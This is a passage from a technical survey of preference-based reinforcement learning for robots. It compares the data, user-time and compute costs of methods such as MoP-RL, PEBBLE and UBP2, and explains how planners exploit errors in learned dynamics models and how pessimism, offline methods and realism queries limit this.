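PEBBLE costs (E + P)n if it explores afresh for every user. But it may not have to. Lee and colleagues designed the exploration phase to use no task reward, so a second user could start from the same exploratory data and the same pre-trained policy. PEBBLE then costs E + Pn. Setting the costs equal gives the break-even points:

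- n = D / (E + P − M) if PEBBLE explores afresh
- n = (D − E) / (P − M) if both methods share their early data

| | Low-dimensional maze | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|
| MoP-RL, first user | 1,030 | 2,508 |
| PEBBLE, first user | 350 | 250 |
| MoP-RL, each later user | 30 | 8 |
| PEBBLE, each later user, exploring afresh | 350 | 250 |
| PEBBLE, each later user, sharing exploration | 200 | 100 |
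| MoP-RL is cheaper from, if PEBBLE explores afresh | 4th user | 11th user |
| MoP-RL is cheaper from, if both share | 6th user | 26th user |

In the maze, the two methods tie at five users when both share exploration, with 1,150 trajectories each. The break-even points in the itch-scratching column are harder to interpret because PEBBLE's final policy performs worse than MoP-RL's. If PEBBLE needed, say, 400 training rollouts per user to reach a reward of −26.9, MoP-RL would need fewer trajectories in total from the sixth user onward, even with shared exploration. PEBBLE might also never reach that reward, in which case there would be no break-even point at that reward.

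In the image maze, MoP-RL used 2,800 rollouts in total, compared with 5,300 or 8,300 for PEBBLE, which still failed. A learned model was therefore the better choice there from the first user, although MoP-RL's success rate was only 25%.

The maze result is sensitive to the gaps in the data. If PEBBLE could have reached 100% with 120 rollouts, the break-even point with shared exploration would move from the fifth user to the tenth. With two demonstrations for each user, MoP-RL would need 20 trajectories per user and would use fewer trajectories in total than PEBBLE from the fifth user instead of the sixth.

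These sums also treat every trajectory as equally long, because the published tables count rollouts, not time steps. If the 1,000 dynamics trajectories were half as long as all the others, they would count as 500, and MoP-RL would need two users instead of four to overtake a version of PEBBLE that explores afresh for each user, so a repeat of the comparison should count time steps.

PEBBLE could probably save more than the table shows by rescoring the first user's training rollouts for the second user. How much this would help depends on how similar the two users' preferences are, because the rollouts mostly show behaviour that the first user liked.

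### What sharing a dynamics model assumes

A dynamics model can serve several users only if the robot still moves as it did when it recorded the data. A new gripper, a heavier tool or a worn joint changes the result of each command, but the model still predicts the old result.

The surroundings must also stay the same, which is a stronger assumption for an assistive arm than for a maze. The force at the arm's tip depends partly on what it touches, and users differ in how soft their forearms are and whether they wear thick sleeves. The model of the arm's movement through free air can be reused between users, but the model of contact may need new data each time.

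Even a modest amount of extra data per user can remove MoP-RL's advantage. Suppose that each new user in the maze example required 200 extra trajectories to update the dynamics model. MoP-RL would then need 230 trajectories per user. Its total would fall below PEBBLE's at the ninth user if PEBBLE explored afresh for each user. If PEBBLE shared its exploration across users, it would need 200 trajectories per user, and MoP-RL's total would never fall below it.

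Finally, the data must cover the new task. Users who want different pressure on the same patch of skin can share a model trained on a range of pressures, but that model won't work for a user who wants the arm to fetch a cup, because the data contain no cups. The number of users in the formulas means the number of reward functions that one dataset can support. One person with six tasks counts as six users if the data cover all six tasks.

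### Comparisons since PEBBLE

PEBBLE dates from 2021, and later model-free methods are stronger. The most useful recent comparison comes from Nabail and colleagues. Their method, UBP2, starts with no recorded data and no dynamics model, so its step count includes all the experience it uses. In their main experiment, every method had a million environment steps on each of ten simulated manipulation tasks. At ten steps a second, a million steps would take a real robot about 28 hours of continuous movement.

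The experiments compared UBP2 with two model-free methods, Meta-Reward-Net and RUNE. RUNE gives the policy a bonus for visiting states where its reward models disagree. The experiments also tested a plain version of UBP2 without its uncertainty bonuses or its rule for selecting queries. The paper describes this version as conceptually similar to MoP-RL. The scores are success rates averaged over all of training, so a method that learns sooner scores higher.

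| Task | UBP2 | Plain model-based version | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tasks | 76.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| Door unlock | 85.8 | 85.2 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Drawer open | 77.7 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Coffee button | 86.2 | 75.3 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Sweep into | 36.4 | 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.3 |

The plain model-based version beat the better of the two model-free methods on seven tasks, but it almost completely failed at "sweep into", and its average was only one point higher than Meta-Reward-Net's. Learning a dynamics model alone therefore gave no clear advantage once the data for that model was counted. Using the models' uncertainty to decide what to try and what to ask about produced the larger gain.

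This result does not directly test MoP-RL, which fits its model in advance and collects preferences over imagined trajectories instead of executed ones. Still, it casts doubt on whether the large savings in the low-dimensional maze would hold on harder tasks once all robot and human time is counted.

UBP2's lead also warrants some caution. Nabail and colleagues tuned the planning horizon for each task, and model-free methods have no such setting to tune. They did not include REED, which reduces the number of labels a model-free method needs. With camera images on two simulated locomotion tasks, both model-based versions beat the model-free methods at walking, but a model-free method beat both at running. The running result is the opposite of the pattern in the image maze, where only the model-based method succeeded.

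The UBP2 paper also proves a bound on regret, the total reward that the robot loses by following its current plans instead of the best policy. The bound's main term grows as √N times factors for how hard the dynamics and reward are to learn, where N is the number of episodes. If those factors stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the bound on average loss per episode. The proof assumes a planner that always finds the best plan and uncertainty estimates from Gaussian processes, a statistical method with well-understood error bars. UBP2 instead uses CEM for planning and ensembles of neural networks for uncertainty estimates. The bound does not cover model-free methods, so only the experiments support the claim that UBP2 is more efficient than they are.

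Learning entirely from existing recordings can also save robot time. Like MoP-RL, the algorithm in *Preference Elicitation* (2024) asks for preferences about rollouts simulated in a learned model of the environment, but it works offline. A new user then needs no robot time until the policy is ready to run. This saves time only if suitable recordings already exist. If someone has to make them, the formulas above still apply. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that current preference-based methods cannot learn reliably offline when the data cover the task poorly, so their offline algorithm plans conservatively with a learned model.

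### The user's time

The same number of queries can take a person different amounts of time. At four seconds per answer, the 60 queries in the low-dimensional maze would take four minutes and the 1,000 in the image maze would take 67 minutes. UBP2's budgets ranged from 500 queries for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail, which would take about half an hour and 11 hours at the same rate. Simulated labellers answered all of these queries, and few real users would spend 11 hours teaching a robot one task.

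Users can spend longer waiting for the robot to train than answering its questions. MoP-RL asked an average of two questions per training rollout in the low-dimensional maze, so a real user would have to stay until the last rollout. In the low-dimensional experiments, its planner tested 200 sequences in each of five rounds, or 1,000 imagined trajectories for every command. Liu and colleagues report that each training run took one to two hours on a single consumer graphics card. Unless much of that time went into fitting the dynamics model beforehand, a user would have to be present for over an hour to give four minutes of answers.

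Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, criticise both ReQueST and MoP-RL for keeping the user in such a loop. Their method, DROPJ, removes it:

1. A world model learns from recorded trajectories.
2. The user steers the agent inside the world model for a few minutes, making mistakes on purpose if they like.
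3. The software draws pairs of segments at random from these imagined drives. The user compares them all and can give a safety reason for each choice.
4. The reward model trains on the answers, and the agent plans with both models.

The planner is used only in the last step, so the user never waits for it. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ with real users on an image-based car-racing game. They report that having the user generate the trajectories took much less computation during training than other strategies, and sometimes improved driving.

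The saving has two drawbacks. The user has to be able to steer, which is easy in a racing game but may be impossible for the person an assistive arm is meant to help. And because all the questions come from one batch of drives, the user never sees what the finished reward model favours. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in Pong when they gathered all their queries at the start. A designer could reduce this risk and keep most of DROPJ's saving by adding a short second round of questions with clips from the planner.

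### A budget for a project

A project team can put all of this on one sheet before choosing a method. The example below applies the low-dimensional maze figures to a physical arm. It assumes that each trajectory lasts 20 seconds at ten steps a second, that resetting the arm takes another 10 seconds, and that both methods use the same early data.

| Item | Learned dynamics (MoP-RL) | Model-free (PEBBLE) |
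|---|---|---|
| Real steps, once | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| Robot time, once | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Real steps per user | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| Robot time per user | 15 min | 1 h 40 min |
| Queries per user | 60 | 60 |
| Minutes per query | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Answering time per user | 4 min | 4 min |
| Computing time per user | Up to 1–2 h | Measure in a trial run |

For three users, the robot time is about nine hours with learned dynamics and just over six without. For ten users, it is nearly 11 hours with learned dynamics and nearly 18 without.

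The rows should be weighted differently because the robot can collect its one-off data without the user, perhaps overnight if it is safe to leave alone, whereas the user has to be there for most of the training rollouts. With two users, learned dynamics require more robot time in total, but their weighted total is still lower if an hour with the user present counts for more than two and a half times as much as an hour of unattended data collection.

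The team should also measure the time per query in a trial run. The four-second figure comes from clips of one or two seconds. If the user has to watch two ten-second clips in turn, 60 queries take at least 20 minutes. The team should then add the hours of anyone who operates or supervises the robot during data collection, which can exceed everything else on the sheet. In Rahtz and colleagues' 3D arena, for example, contractors spent 160 hours recording trajectories.

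Computing time matters most when it holds up the robot or the user. In the example, the arm moves for only 15 minutes per user, but the session could last an hour or more if the planner is slow. A faster graphics card may then save more of the user's time than a better way of choosing queries. The count should also include testing. For each user, 16 test rollouts add eight minutes and 30 held-out comparisons add two.

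## Finding and limiting errors that the planner exploits

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and some plans score highly only because a model is wrong about them. When a plan or policy does well in the learned model because of such errors but fails in reality, researchers call it model exploitation. Ordinary prediction errors compound whatever the robot does, but exploitation is worse because the search favours plans whose predicted reward is too high.

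### A hole in the wall

Suppose a wall stands between a robot and its goal in a maze. Going around it takes seven steps. The recordings contain few collisions with this wall, and the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through it and reach the goal in three steps. The goal is worth 10 points, each step costs 1, and the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after seven steps.

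| Plan | Imagined return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Through the wall | 7 | −7 |
| Around the wall | 3 | 3 |

The planner chooses the first plan, and the real robot pushes against the wall. Replanning after every step doesn't help. The robot observes that it hasn't moved, but the model makes the same wrong prediction from the same position, so the robot pushes again.

Small random errors cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 10 points, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 13.2 on average, so the chosen plan will score about 3.2 points less than predicted, even though the estimates are right on average. A more thorough search makes the problem slightly worse. With 10,000 plans, the average shortfall grows to about 3.9 points.

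### How task preferences can reinforce the error

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses a similar maze to show why human answers may not correct the model. A person compares two imagined clips with the same start and goal. In one, the robot takes seven steps around the wall, and in the other it takes three steps through it. A person asked which clip does the task better may well choose the path through the wall because it is faster.

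The damage depends on what the reward model learns from that answer. It might correctly learn that reaching the goal sooner is better, in which case the dynamics model would still be wrong about the wall but the reward model would be right. However, a reward model that scores states and actions might instead assign the reward to the action that distinguishes the two clips, which is pushing towards the wall from the cell beside it. In reality this action leaves the robot where it is, so the robot can repeat it and collect the learned reward each time. If a push scores 1 and a step on the way around scores 0.2, seven pushes earn 7 points and the seven-step route earns 1.4. The dynamics error has then caused a reward error, so the planner would keep pushing even with a perfect dynamics model.

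Showing people the behaviour that the current reward favours usually exposes reward errors, but it can fail here because the person sees the robot reach the goal quickly and approves.

### Telling dynamics errors from reward errors

When a plan disappoints, the engineer needs to know which model to fix. Let r̂ be the learned reward and r the user's true reward. The gap between what the models predicted and what the user got is the sum of two parts:

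- **Dynamics part:** the imagined trajectory's score under r̂, minus the real trajectory's score under r̂
- **Reward part:** the real trajectory's score under r̂, minus its score under r

To measure the error from the dynamics model, the engineer can run the plan on the robot, record what happens and score the recording with the same reward model. In the maze, the imagined trajectory scores 7 and the recording scores −7, so the dynamics error is 14 points. The error from the reward model depends on the user's hidden reward, so measuring it requires the user's answers. The user can compare the recording with other real clips, and the engineer can check whether the reward model predicts those choices. If an arm raises its elbow exactly as predicted and the user dislikes it, the error is in the reward model, not the dynamics model.

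An engineer who knows only which plan did better in reality cannot tell whether the error is in the dynamics or the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) proves that whenever wrong dynamics reverse the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would produce a reversal under the correct dynamics. The converse does not hold. If the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, the dynamics cannot affect any policy's value, but a wrong reward can still reverse the ranking. The engineer therefore has to compare predicted and recorded states as well as scores.

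### What the exploitability theorem proves

The paper defines exploitation by how models rank policies, not by the size of their errors. Two dynamics models are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π is better under one model and π′ is better under the other. If one model is the real world and the other is learned, using the learned model to choose between π and π′ selects the worse policy. By this definition, a learned model that overestimates every policy by 5 points is harmless, but a nearly accurate one may be exploitable if its small errors reverse the ranking of two policies.

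The main result is that exploitation is almost unavoidable when the set of policies contains some policy together with all slight adjustments of its action probabilities. A learned model is then exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in the set exactly as the real world does, or unless either the model or the real world gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality, the old and new policies are ranked in opposite orders in the model and in reality. If no small change to any policy does this, the two rankings must agree completely. The result still holds when the set of policies is limited to those that are nearly optimal, or to those that almost always choose the same action in each state. Discarding obviously bad behaviour therefore doesn't remove the problem.

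The theorem is less alarming for robots than the paper's title suggests. It covers only finite sets of states and actions, but a robot arm has continuous positions and commands. It also proves only that a reversal exists. The two policies might differ very little in score, and a planner might never evaluate either of them. The theorem doesn't apply to a planner that chooses from a finite list of plans, although the paper finds no simple condition that would make such a list safe.

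To separate trivial reversals from serious ones, the paper calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite orders and both differences exceed ε. It then derives a safe horizon, the longest planning horizon at which this cannot happen:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The error δ is the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state, taken at the state and action where it is largest. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they have no outcomes in common. The horizon is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight.

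With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error tenfold, to 0.001, extends it only to about 33. Because δ measures the worst-case error, a single hole in a modeled wall reduces the safe horizon to 2 steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. The model assigns probability 1 to the robot passing through the wall, but the real robot never does, so δ = 1.

### How far apart can imagined and real value be?

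A more useful bound adds up the errors along the route that a policy actually takes in the model. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of it. The derivation compares hybrid rollouts, which start in the learned model and finish in reality:

1. Let Wⱼ be the policy's expected return if the model determines the first j steps and reality determines the rest. For a task of H steps, W₀ is the real value and W_H is the imagined value.
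2. The total gap W₀ − W_H is the sum of the differences between neighbours, (W₀ − W₁) + (W₁ − W₂) + … + (W_{H−1} − W_H), because the terms in between cancel.
3. Two neighbouring hybrids are identical except for one step, which follows reality in one and the model in the other. Both then continue in reality.
4. That step leads to different states with a probability of at most d, the total variation distance for that state and action. If it leads to the same state, nothing changes.
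5. If it leads to different states, the expected returns can differ by at most R_max, the range of possible returns for a whole trajectory. Each pair of neighbours therefore differs by at most the average d at that step, multiplied by R_max.

Adding up the steps gives:

|real value − imagined value| ≤ R_max × E[Σₜ d(sₜ, aₜ)]

The average E is taken over rollouts in the model, so an engineer who knew d could calculate the bound without moving the robot. Pace and colleagues measure error by the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice d. Their bound is therefore valid but twice as large as necessary.

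Pace and colleagues assume that the return of every whole trajectory lies between 0 and R_max, which is easy to misread as the largest reward for one step. If each of 50 steps can give up to 1 point, R_max is 50. Suppose the first action leads to a state that gives no reward from then on, while the model predicts a state that gives 1 point at each of the remaining 49 steps. If the model makes no other errors, the sum of d is 1 and the gap is 49, so a bound using R_max = 1 would be false.

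Two hypothetical 20-step plans can each earn up to 1 point per step, so R_max = 20. Plan A stays in regions with ample data, where d is 0.002 at every step. Plan B has the same error for 17 steps, but its other three steps cross a region with little data, where d is 0.3.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined value | 15 | 18 |
| Sum of d | 0.04 | 0.934 |
| Largest possible gap | 0.8 | 18.7 |
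| Guaranteed real value | 14.2 | 0 |

Plan B may really be worth 18, but the bound guarantees only the minimum possible return of zero. A planner chooses B if it ranks plans by imagined value and A if it ranks them by guaranteed value.

The bound also shows why long horizons are a problem. If d is the same at every step and the robot can earn up to 1 point per step, the sum of errors is H × d and R_max is H. The largest gap is then H² × d, which quadruples when the horizon doubles.

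Total variation distance is a poor measure for a robot arm with a deterministic model, because it counts a prediction that is 1 mm off as completely wrong. An engineer can instead use the distance between the predicted and real positions, if nearby positions lead to similar returns. For example, if errors change the later return by at most 0.5 points per millimeter, twenty errors of 0.1 mm allow a gap of at most 1 point. But this assumption fails near contact, where 1 mm can determine whether the arm scratches an object or misses it.

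### Pessimism

Pessimism means ranking behaviour by a cautious estimate of its value. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

The uncertainty u is a proxy for the unknown true error d, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Pace and colleagues take the largest disagreement between any two networks in a dynamics ensemble and multiply it by R_max. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two earlier algorithms. MOPO subtracts a penalty based on disagreement, while MOReL stops the imagined rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold.

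In theory, a large enough penalty makes the imagined value a lower bound on the real one. The proof by Pace and colleagues requires the true dynamics to be among the models that u compares, and five networks trained on the same recordings may not meet this condition. If all five make the same wrong prediction, such as that the robot passes through the wall, their disagreement is zero and so is the penalty. Pessimism therefore protects only against errors on which the networks disagree. Pace and colleagues set λ by hand because their theory gives no value that can be calculated in practice.

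Uehara and Sun (2021) present an algorithm called CPPO in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*. CPPO considers all the dynamics models that fit a fixed dataset well and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. With enough data, this policy does nearly as well as, or better than, any policy that the data covers. The data covers a policy if, for every state and action, the policy's share of visits is at most some constant C times the data's share. If a policy spends 10% of its time pressing through a sleeve and this makes up only 0.1% of the recordings, C must be at least 100. If the recordings contain no sleeves, no finite C exists, and the guarantee doesn't apply to that policy.

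This is a much weaker requirement than covering everything the robot could do, but the true dynamics must belong to the class of models the algorithm can represent. Uehara and Sun also assume a known reward, though they consider the extension to an unknown one straightforward.

Pessimism can also lead a planner to choose a worse action. Pace and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true success rates are 80% and 40%. The learned model estimates 50% for both, with an uncertainty of 40 percentage points for the better action and 10 for the worse one. Subtracting the uncertainty gives worst cases of 10% and 40%, so the pessimistic planner picks the worse action. More data about the better action would correct this, but a robot learning offline cannot collect any.

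### Learning only from recordings

A robot that keeps practising will eventually try a plan that relies on an error in its model, see it fail and correct the model, but a robot that learns offline can't. Three methods combine preferences with offline data. They differ in which behaviour provides the training pairs and who labels them.

**OPRL** (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*) samples random pairs of segments from the recordings and asks the user to compare the pair on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees most. If a fraction p of the networks rates the first segment higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest for an even split. After the last query, the reward model assigns a reward to every recorded transition, and a standard offline algorithm trains the policy. OPRL doesn't train a dynamics model,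 so the user judges only real motion and cannot reward an imagined one, such as passing through a wall.

Shin and colleagues first checked whether the usual test tasks need a correct reward. They replaced every reward in the dataset with zero or with the dataset's average, then trained policies as usual. In one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, the policy scored 1,193 with a constant reward and 1,152 with the true one. A good score there doesn't measure the quality of the learned reward, because the algorithm can succeed by imitating the data. In a medium-sized maze, the score fell from 135 with the true reward to 35 or below with a constant one. They kept five tasks in which the reward mattered.

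The results below are averages of three runs. They are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Task | Random queries | Queries chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 |
| Cheetah, random data | 96 | 114 |
| Traffic merging | 110 | 89 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 105 |

The two mazes needed only 10 to 15 answers. Choosing by disagreement beat random choice on four of the five tasks, although the paper's discussion claims it did so on all five.

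OPRL can also combine pieces of recorded behaviour into something new. It learned to circle an open maze from recordings of a point moving between random places, none of which showed a full circuit. Trained on random movements of a cart with a pole, it learned to keep the pole upright and in view for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the data. A synthetic labeller answered most of the queries, but in a pilot study, six people all successfully taught the circling behaviour. In the medium maze, the best version trained on human answers scored 123, compared with 135 with the true reward.

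**Sim-OPRL**, the method of Pace and colleagues, asks about imagined rollouts instead:

1. It trains five dynamics networks on the recordings.
2. For each network in its reward ensemble, it trains the policy that would be best if that network were right, with a penalty for uncertain dynamics.
3. It runs these policies in the learned model and selects the two trajectories whose comparison the reward networks disagree on most.
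4. The user answers, and the reward ensemble trains on all the answers so far. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. The final policy maximises the predicted reward minus penalties for uncertainty in both the dynamics and the reward.

Sim-OPRL is pessimistic about dynamics because there is little point in asking the user about a trajectory that may be impossible. It is optimistic about preferences while it can still query the user. It considers any behaviour that would be best under a still-plausible reward, since asking is a safe way to find out whether the user prefers that behaviour. It stops being optimistic in step 5, when it can no longer ask.

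The next table shows how many answers each method needed to score within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. OPRL selected its queries by uncertainty. The online method, PbOP, used rollouts from the real test environment both for its queries and to improve its dynamics model.

| Task | OPRL | Sim-OPRL | PbOP (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small example, "Star" | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
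| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Cheetah, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment (simulated) | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed between 23% and 87% fewer preference labels than OPRL, with the largest reduction on the simplest task. These labels came from the true reward, so the comparison did not include human mistakes or blurred clips. In the Star task, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed the penalty for uncertain dynamics from either the query rollouts or the final policy.

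The guarantee for Sim-OPRL limits how far its policy can fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is:

H × R_max × C_T / √N_o + κ / √N_p

N_o is the number of recorded transitions, N_p the number of answers, and C_T measures how poorly the recordings cover the best policy. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the second term but leaves the first, the dynamics term, unchanged, so more feedback cannot make up for missing dynamics data. Suppose the target is a shortfall of 20 points. If the dynamics term is 5, the second term can be as large as 15. If the dynamics term is 15, the second term must fall to 5, which takes nine times as many answers. The corresponding bound for OPRL multiplies the second term by a further factor, which can be large if the recorded segments provide little information about the best policy.

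These formulas show which quantities matter, but an engineer can't use them to estimate how many queries to plan for. The constant κ grows with R_max because an answer carries little information when one option is obviously better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is about 9.5 when R_max is 2 and about 22,000 when R_max is 10. The experiments used far fewer answers than such constants would suggest.

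**LEASE** (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of human answers needed by automatically labelling pairs of trajectories generated by a dynamics model. It first trains a reward ensemble on a small set of human comparisons, then uses the ensemble to predict which trajectory in each generated pair the user would choose. It keeps a predicted label only if the ensemble's confidence is high and its variance is low, and trains the reward further on the human and automatic labels together.

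For example, a filter might keep a pair for which three networks predict a 97%, 95% and 96% chance that the user prefers the first trajectory. It might reject a pair with predictions of 97%, 60% and 95% because they differ too much, and one with 55%, 54% and 56% because they are all close to 50%. Choosing queries for people works the opposite way, by looking for pairs on which the predictions differ. A system could combine the two methods by sending those pairs to the user and automatically labeling the pairs that pass the filter.

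The LEASE paper reports performance comparable to its baseline with fewer human labels on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets. It also derives a bound on the reward model's error on new data and a guarantee of policy improvement. Shin and colleagues tested constant rewards on tasks from the same collection, so a comparable score is good evidence for the learned reward only on tasks where constant rewards do worse.

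The automatic labels contain no new information about the user, and they can strengthen a mistake. LEASE's filter measures uncertainty about the reward, not about the dynamics. If all the reward networks rank the three-step route higher, a clip of the robot moving through the wall can pass the filter with high confidence. A filter based on disagreement between dynamics models would catch only some of these clips.

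### Repairing the model by asking what is realistic

Pessimism leaves the model's errors in place and tries to keep the planner away from them. RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, tries to correct them by asking people which of two clips is more physically realistic, rather than which does the task better. Someone who would choose a shortcut through a wall as the better way to do the task can still recognise that robots don't pass through walls.

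The answers train the dynamics model directly. For a segment σ, the model's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to each transition:

ℓ(σ) = Σₜ log T̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

RENEW puts this in the Bradley–Terry formula where the predicted return would normally go:

P(σ₁ is more realistic than σ₂) = exp ℓ(σ₁) / [exp ℓ(σ₁) + exp ℓ(σ₂)]

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that the robot passes through the wall and a 40% chance that it stops. For a single transition, the formula predicts a 40% chance that the person will call stopping more realistic. If the person does so, the loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Training raises the probability of stopping, and once it reaches 90%, the loss is 0.11.

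RENEW chooses starting states in proportion to how much the models in a dynamics ensemble disagree about them. It then samples possible next states from the model, and a labeler picks the most plausible one. RENEW recalculates the disagreement after each round of training. In the main test, each network was first trained on 500 recorded transitions in a maze. The table gives the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly after 1,600 labels, averaged over ten runs.

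| Maze | Before | Random queries | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In the 10 × 10 maze, RENEW removed more than three quarters of the errors. Its advantage over random queries was smaller in the two larger mazes, where the uncertainty ranges overlap. The experiment did not test whether a planner did better in the repaired model. A maze with 100 open cells and four moves per cell has 400 transitions, so 97.2% accuracy would leave about 11 wrong, and one of them could be a hole on the way to the goal.

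Learning dynamics from scratch this way took about a million labels to roughly match the error of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions, although on one sliding-tile puzzle the million labels did much better. At four seconds per answer, a million labels would take about 1,100 hours, whereas a robot that records ten transitions a second collects 1,000 in less than two minutes. Even the 1,600 labels for the maze would take about one and three quarter hours. Realism queries therefore make sense only for repairing a model that is already mostly right, in places where recording more data would be dangerous or impossible.

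The labeller was also a program that knew the true dynamics and chose whichever prediction was closer to them. People can probably spot an arm passing through a table, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues say they are targeting such obvious violations. Errors in contact force would be much harder to see. In two control tasks with continuous states, random queries beat RENEW when both methods compared two candidates at a time.

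Like pessimism, RENEW handles confident errors poorly, because it samples the possible next states from the model itself. If the model gives the robot only a 1% probability of stopping at the wall, two samples will differ about 2% of the time. In nearly all other pairs, both clips show the robot passing through the wall, so the person has no correct option to choose. An interface could offer "neither is possible" as an answer, which would at least warn the engineer about that part of the model.

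### Four checks, in order

To compare imagined and real returns, the engineer should run a few of the planner's own plans on the robot and score the imagined and real trajectories with the same reward model. Testing only previously recorded behaviour can miss exploitation, because it appears in the plans that the planner selects. If the average gap between imagined and real returns is 0.5 points for recorded behaviour and 4 points for the selected plans, the search is probably exploiting errors. The engineer should also check whether the imagined and real returns rank the plans in the same order. Ten plans give 45 pairs to compare, and a few reversals between nearly equal plans matter less than one between a good plan and a failure.

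**Somebody should watch the ten or so highest-scoring plans** and judge first whether each is physically possible, then whether it does the task well. Objects that vanish, sudden jumps and contact without resistance suggest a dynamics error. If the movement is possible but unwanted, the reward is the more likely cause, and further preference queries should help. This check needs no robot time, so an offline project can do it even if it can't do the first check.

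If halving the planning horizon closes most of the gap, accumulated error is the likely cause, and the shorter horizon may be enough to fix it. If the gap remains, the error is probably close to the robot's current state. The way the planner scores its plans can make this test misleading. Vesessook and Yang studied this problem in model predictive control in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*. Scoring only the final predicted state can make a good model look bad, because the robot replans before it gets there. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part of the plan fixed the problem on two tasks, and summing costs along the plan helped substantially on a broader set. Both changes are worth trying before blaming the dynamics model.

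When the model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through a wall, the useful new recordings are those from the states and actions in the failed plans, including the collision itself if the robot can make contact gently. A thousand more transitions from open corridors won't correct the error. If the robot can't collect the recordings needed, the engineer can increase the penalty for uncertainty, forbid the region outright, or use realism queries for errors that people can see. The first check then needs repeating with new plans, because the planner may find another error to exploit.

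## Keeping training and deployment safe

Running the planner's best plans on the robot shows whether they exploit a model error, but a bad plan can hurt someone during the test. The robot can cause harm while it collects data for the dynamics model, while the user gives feedback, and while it acts on what it has learned, including during tests. Imagined queries remove the risk of robot accidents only during feedback, and only if the robot stays still while the user answers.

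| Method | Collecting data | Learning from feedback | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE (model-free) | A policy seeks unfamiliar states | The robot practises with each new reward | The trained policy runs |
| MoP-RL | The robot acts at random or seeks unfamiliar states | The robot runs an episode between batches of queries | A planner chooses each command |
| ReQueST in the 3D arena | People steer | The robot stays still | A planner chooses 50 commands at a time |
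| DROPJ | People steer, sometimes into trouble on purpose | The robot stays still | A planner chooses 4 commands at a time |

These risks should be counted separately because they grow differently. Suppose data collection causes five accidents, and the finished robot then has one accident in every 100 uses. After 500 uses, the robot has caused as many accidents as data collection did. After 5,000 uses, it has caused ten times as many. A method that makes training safer but the finished robot slightly more dangerous can therefore do more harm overall.

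### Learning about an edge without falling off it

Rahtz and colleagues' 3D arena has two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent eats an apple by moving close to it. An episode lasts up to 900 steps, or about 15 seconds. The version with an open edge comes in three sizes, with the apples kept in the same area, so a larger arena leaves more room for error.

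Scoring clips took much less time than the 160 person-hours that 20 contractors spent recording data for the dynamics model. One contractor spent eight hours scoring 500 imagined clips of random behaviour. The researchers trained a reward model on these scores and used it to generate 100 clips with high predicted reward and 100 with low predicted reward, which took another two hours to score. The total of ten person-hours may be too low, because the paper also reports that each clip took about 90 seconds. At that rate, scoring all 700 would take 17.5 hours.

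The contractors drew curves, called reward sketches, instead of comparing clips. Each curve gave every moment a score between −1 and 1 and dropped straight to −1 when the agent came too close to the edge. The 700 sketches produced about 25,000 scores, while 700 comparisons would have produced 700 choices, so the experiment doesn't show how many comparisons the same task would need.

| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
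|---|---|---|
| Model-free, trained on the true reward | 3 | More than 900 in training, even in the best case |
| ReQueST with reward sketches | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer in training |
| Random movement | 1 | In about half of the test episodes |

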